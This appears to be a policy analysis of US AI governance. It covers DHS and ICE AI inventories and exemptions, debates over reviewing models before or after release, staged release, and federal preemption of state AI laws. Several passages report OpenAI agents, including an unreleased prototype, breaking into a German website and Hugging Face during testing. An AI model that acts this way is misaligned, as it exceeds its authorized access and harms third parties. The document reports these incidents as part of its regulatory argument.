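*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026), an October analysis for the legal website Just Security, concluded that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, it argues that the inventory gives the public too little detail to assess the risks and effects of particular systems.

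Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. The two conclusions can be reconciled because GAO checked whether the information was present, not whether the systems were accurate, and reported before DHS missed the April deadline.

Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* found more than 80% of the risk-management fields empty across all DHS records. Most of those blanks were allowed, because OMB requires most of the fields only for deployed high-impact uses, and about three-quarters of DHS's active uses in January were not high-impact. The more serious problem is how DHS decided which uses were exempt.

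### Does human review make a tool low-risk?

DHS usually justified an exemption by saying that the AI only supported a decision. One example is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that gives deportation officers addresses extracted from arrest records and warrants. DHS says the tool is not a principal basis for officers' actions because they check the results before deciding what to do.

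Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this reasoning a fallacy. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, which supports part of Froude's objection. DHS can still argue that an address is not the reason for an arrest. But if ELITE supplies an old address and the officer doesn't notice, agents may turn up at the home of someone unconnected to the case.

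The quality of human review also depends on having enough reviewers. An Agriculture Department technology official describes keeping a human in the loop as unsustainable after staff cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An agency in that position cannot safely use human review as a reason to skip other safeguards.

Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be harder to evade, but it could cover harmless search tools and create too much paperwork for reviewers. The Biden memo took a middle course, covering AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. Brookings matched entries from 2024 and 2025 and found that 175 risky uses had kept an equivalent label and 32 had lost it. More than half of the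 downgrades relied on the "principal basis" wording. They included software that helps FBI field offices prioritise threats.

Agencies can disagree about whether a hiring tool is high-impact. ICE classed its résumé-screening tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score applicants, as high-impact and had retired it by July. In August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) said AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Another agency could now use a similar tool with fewer safeguards, even though pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

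### What auditors have found

Auditors have repeatedly found that agencies' AI inventories are unreliable, in part because they are incomplete. A DHS inspector general's audit found 66 uses that the department listed internally but left out of public reporting without formal justification, according to EconoTimes. The Small Business Administration published no inventories from 2021 to 2024. It released its first in March 2026, with seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026).

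Inventory entries can also be wrong. In 2024 GAO checked the two cybersecurity uses in DHS's inventory and found that one was not AI. GAO has also audited the Internal Revenue Service and made eight recommendations, including one to introduce thorough quality checks on inventory entries.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no high-impact AI uses, but its inspector general said in September that it needed to classify such uses better. The agency also needed an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The White House budget office's memo M-25-21 had required large agencies to convene one by early July 2025.

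In March, GAO (2026) found that OMB's own guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified, a gap that increased the risk of agencies disclosing sensitive data.

### Waivers, used and unused

Formal waivers have been rare. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, where the chief AI officer waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

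A low number of waivers is not strong evidence of compliance. An agency must justify each waiver to OMB, summarise it publicly and renew it every year, but it can avoid all the minimum requirements for a use by deciding that the use is not high-impact. Agencies had made 110 such decisions about uses that OMB presumed to be high-impact.

DHS has since given itself a broader waiver. Its new internal directive, in effect since September, lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that the officer can grant these waivers without independent review, public notice or an expiry date.

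A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer should not be able to use one to bypass M-25-21. DHS's own bans are easier to waive where they go further than OMB's rules.

### Agencies as their own judges

Each agency decides whether its use of AI is high-impact, reviews its own impact assessment and grants its own waivers. The chief AI officer who oversees compliance must also promote the agency's use of AI. OMB can ask to see an agency's decisions, but OMB's memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone whom Mobile Fortify misidentified could not sue just because ICE had skipped the assessment.

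The practical case for this arrangement is that a doctor at Veterans Affairs knows better than a budget official what a missed polyp means, and that OMB could not review hundreds of systems in depth. An outside body could instead check a sample, starting with downgrades and long-running pilots. Inspectors general are well placed to do this because they can see confidential records and do not run the programmes, though President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

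The administration's main argument for lighter rules is that they would speed up adoption. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, a federal technology official, blamed unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules for agencies' slow adoption of AI. Delay does harm if a tool would help doctors find cancer earlier or get benefits to people sooner. But the strictest safeguards apply to only about one use in eight. Brookings attributes slow adoption largely to shortages of skilled staff, cautious management, purchasing and funding problems, and low public trust. Weaker safeguards would do little about most of these problems and could reduce public trust further.

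### National security exemptions

M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command military forces. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from its requirements for high-impact AI. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses of AI, but it must apply the safeguards to high-impact AI outside national security systems. OMB says other policies, including a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, govern the excluded systems.

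Some of the most consequential uses are therefore missing from the inventory. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude to help with the attack on Venezuela in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro. Publishing details of such a system in advance could have warned the target. That risk is a good reason to keep an entry secret, but it doesn't justify skipping review by an independent reviewer with security clearance.

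The case for secrecy is weaker for an app that agents use on the street, since the people they photograph already know it exists. DHS could publish Mobile Fortify's error rate without revealing whom ICE is looking for. An agency that has to hide some uses could at least publish how many. OMB already requires something similar when an agency waives a requirement for a use that it withholds from its public inventory. The agency must still include that use in its published total of uses with a waived requirement.

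## The dispute over reviewing before or after release

Most people in this debate want some kind of review. They disagree about whether officials should be able to hold a model back until it passes a test or should act only once it is in use. They also disagree about whether the federal government or the states should review models.

### Arguments for review after release

Whether a model's answer does harm often depends on who asked for it. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a model that writes a persuasive email. An advertiser and a fraudster could send the same text, and only the fraudster's link would be malicious, so someone testing the model cannot tell the two uses apart. If that is typical, officials will learn more from watching how people use a model than from testing it before release.

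This argument is convincing for fraud, biased hiring and bad medical advice. It is weaker for a model that can design a pathogen, because the instructions are dangerous in almost anyone's hands and a tester can recognise them before release. Review after release also depends on evidence from use reaching government officials. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a German website and turned it into a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that company officials learned of this weeks before the public did and kept it quiet.

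Approval in advance also delays products that would have been safe. Suppose a review takes *t* days and the model is worth *B* dollars a day to its users. The review is worth having if

p × q × H > t × B

where *p* is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *q* is the chance that the review prevents harm that later checks would not, and *H* is the size of that harm. For a model worth $20 million a day, a 30-day review costs $600 million. If *q* is one half and the flaw could do $50 billion of damage, the review pays for itself when the chance of such a flaw is above 2.4%. If the flaw could do only $1 billion of damage, no probability is high enough.

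The numbers are invented, but they show how people who expect ordinary harms and people who expect catastrophes can reach opposite conclusions by the same reasoning. A government can also reduce *t* by testing a model while the developer is still running its own tests.

Critics expect licensing to protect large firms from competition, an objection that Narayanan and Kapoor raised in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). If approval costs every applicant about the same, it takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $2 million approval would cost 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 4% for one with revenue of $50 million.

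How much this matters depends on who has to apply. If a chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. The $2 million would add 1.4% to that, which is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford the run. Delay could still hurt a start-up with one product more than a company with ten. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover smaller firms.

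Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs many AI start-ups, wants lawmakers to regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal whatever tool someone uses, and a rule against harmful conduct doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. Such rules work best when a person has chosen to do harm. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so a law against malicious use would have had no obvious defendant. Lawmakers could still regulate conduct by making developers liable for what their agents do, but the case would begin after the damage.

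### Arguments for review before release

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues made an influential case for acting earlier. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and, as one option, licences.

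The argument for review before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can undo their release. Officials who want a say over a dangerous model need to have it before the developer publishes the weights.

The best reply is that officials should consider a model's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Anyone can already download GLM-5.2, so stopping an American company from publishing an equally capable model would protect almost nobody. That is a good reason to allow the release of most open models. But it does not apply to the first model with a new dangerous ability, and somebody has to test a model before release to know whether it is the first.

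Some dangerous conduct happens before any release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research warned that companies could use their most capable systems internally with little outside oversight. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release.

That attack is a poor example for supporters of licensing, however, because OpenAI was not trying to sell the prototype, so a licence to sell models would not have prevented it. To cover such cases, a law would have to require review when a model reaches a certain level of ability, or when its developer does something risky with it, such as testing its hacking skills with the safeguards off.

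Reports on a fixed schedule can also become outdated. METR found in 2025 that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recently about every four months. At the faster rate, task length would grow by about 70% between quarterly reports and eightfold between annual audits.

Approval before release also goes out of date once the developer retrains the model. Both kinds of review would stay more current if changes to the model triggered them, as the EU code of practice already provides for some updates.

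### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime, outside partners studied how people might misuse the model, as Irene Solaiman and colleagues describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

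Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with a far more capable model. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put the model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of trend. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

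A government could attach a review to each stage:

| Stage | Who has the model | What reviewers can learn | What officials could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and agents | Whether agents stay within their limits on real systems | Stop the model before outsiders get it |
| Trusted partners | A few dozen organisations | What skilled users can do with it | End the trial |
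| Hosted public service | Anyone with an account | Common misuse and rare failures | Restrict or withdraw it |
| Open weights | Anyone | How people modify it, if they publish the results | Warn potential victims |

Each stage of a staged release produces evidence about the next while officials can still reverse course. A mistake that reaches 50 partners usually does less harm than one that reaches 500 million users. Staging also reduces the harm from delay, because some people benefit from the model during the review.

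But a staged release delays only the developer's own model. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the largest GPT-2, two Brown University graduates published a replica of the same size. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind a leading American model at hacking, so a staged release today may not give defenders much longer than that.

Early access is also valuable, so whoever picks the partners can use it to favour friends. A bank left off the list stays vulnerable while its rivals fix their software. Partners also use a model differently from the public, so a bank's security team will not discover how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager.

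### Splits among companies and safety advocates

OpenAI has changed its position more than once. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In 2026 the company proposed binding federal rules, including liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI gave far more detail on preempting state laws than on how to measure models. If Congress preempted state laws before settling how to measure models, developers could escape state rules before anyone knew how to apply the federal ones.

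Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law. Hashim still fears that the draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in 2026 could prevent stronger regulation later.

Many of the remaining supporters of regulation have settled for less than licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the states' shift from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over California's SB 1047.

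Safety advocates also disagree among themselves. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which would make the timing of its review irrelevant. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, thinks writing perfect rules and never changing them will not work. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he instead calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

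The Trump administration has moved towards earlier checks. Bullock writes that officials dismissed national security concerns about AI for months, then changed their tone after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, although no federal statute requires such audits.

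### Washington or the states?

State lawmakers introduced 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and enacted 280, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). Companies argue that Congress should replace the 50 sets of state rules with one, because a model is the same product everywhere and separate rules add cost without adding safety.

The total exaggerates the problem for developers of frontier models, since the three state laws written for them are nearly identical. But the companies also argue that state rules can be undemocratic, because a California rule can shape how a developer in Texas trains its models even though Texans had no vote on it.

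The states reply that no federal law exists to replace theirs. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, reports that a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress in September to establish a comprehensive framework immediately. A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, similarly complains in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that developers lack clear legal obligations and federal agencies lack formal direction. California's law is the only one of the three in force until New York's and Illinois's take effect in January. Without it, developers would currently have no general duty to report a critical safety incident to any American government.

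### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump tried to limit state AI laws with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 11 December 2025 (White House, 2025). He wrote that the country needed a "minimally burdensome national standard" and that the administration must check the most "onerous" state laws until it had one.

A state law gives way to a valid federal statute, or to a regulation that Congress has authorised. A president's instructions to federal officials are neither, so the order has to work indirectly, through lawsuits and regulatory steps, as Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) explains. Progress has been uneven:

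| Instruction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | 10 January 2026 | Created by a memo of 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in late April |
| Limits on broadband money for states on the list | 11 March 2026 | Guidance on the money still missing in late September |
| FTC statement on preemption | 11 March 2026 | Draft released for comment on 1 July |
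| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national reporting standard | 90 days after the list | Cannot fall due until the list appears |
| Proposal for Congress | No date | Published on 20 March |

The date of the memo comes from S&P Global Market Intelligence, and the status of the list comes from Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Two House Republicans had urged the Commerce Department to look at Colorado's AI law and New York's RAISE Act (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). The department has repeatedly missed its own deadlines for explaining how states may use the broadband money, and senators from both parties have complained (Roll Call, *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds*, 2026).

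Two of the instructions affect review after release. One requires the Commerce Department to flag state laws that may compel companies to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution, including the First Amendment. The First Amendment argument has some precedent. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech. California could answer that an incident report, like a carmaker's crash report, contains facts about a product rather than the company's views.

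The FCC must also consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would be the most direct way to replace state reporting rules, but the commission regulates communications, and Congress has not clearly given it authority over AI models. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the commission's blanket ban on state net-neutrality rules after the commission had given up its own power over the subject.

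The FTC's draft statement concerns state laws that would require a model to alter truthful output, which the FTC argues would deceive customers. In it, the FTC calls a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its argument hardly applies to SB 53, because a developer can report an incident to California without changing its model's answers.

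### The lawsuits so far

The only state law Trump named in the order was Colorado's (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined the case on 24 April. The Justice Department argues that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempts some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

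Three days later, a magistrate judge put the case on hold with both sides' agreement. Colorado cannot enforce the law, or any replacement passed in the same session, until after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to request the injunction until the state has finished its detailed rules. By mid-November, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed neither a request nor a ruling.

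Meanwhile, Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement for the state's AI law on 14 May, which relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The FTC's July draft was therefore aimed at a law Colorado had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The federal government has not won a ruling in Colorado, but pressure from two lawsuits may have helped weaken the state's rules.

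The Justice Department has also backed xAI in its lawsuit over a Minnesota law (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The law bans AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI says the ban violates freedom of speech. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

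Neither case tests whether a state can make a developer report incidents, publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. A federal victory in Colorado would threaten other laws on algorithmic discrimination, but not SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination. Six months after the order, other states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

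In November the Justice Department set up a separate task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases on AI misuse, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The department is now suing states over their AI rules while preparing to police some of the same technology.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress can override state laws but has repeatedly failed to agree on how. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans were trying again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump signed the order a few weeks later.

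The bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have preempted state laws on developing models for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper notes that it threatened the three frontier laws but not state rules on companion chatbots. The draft's distinction between development and use is hard to apply when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer during a test, because the model has already harmed someone while still in development.

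The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause was narrower, but it covered audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, which are the states' main tools for reviewing frontier models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revision of 19 November calls instead for "floor preemption", which would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast. Companies would get a national minimum, but not the single national rule they asked for.

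Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law requires developers to report a break-in by an AI agent within 72 hours, while a state law gives them 15 days but also requires them to report near misses. A court could enforce the stricter parts of both, which would bring back the double compliance that companies object to. Or it could compare the laws as a whole, and judges would have to decide whether faster or broader reporting protects people better.
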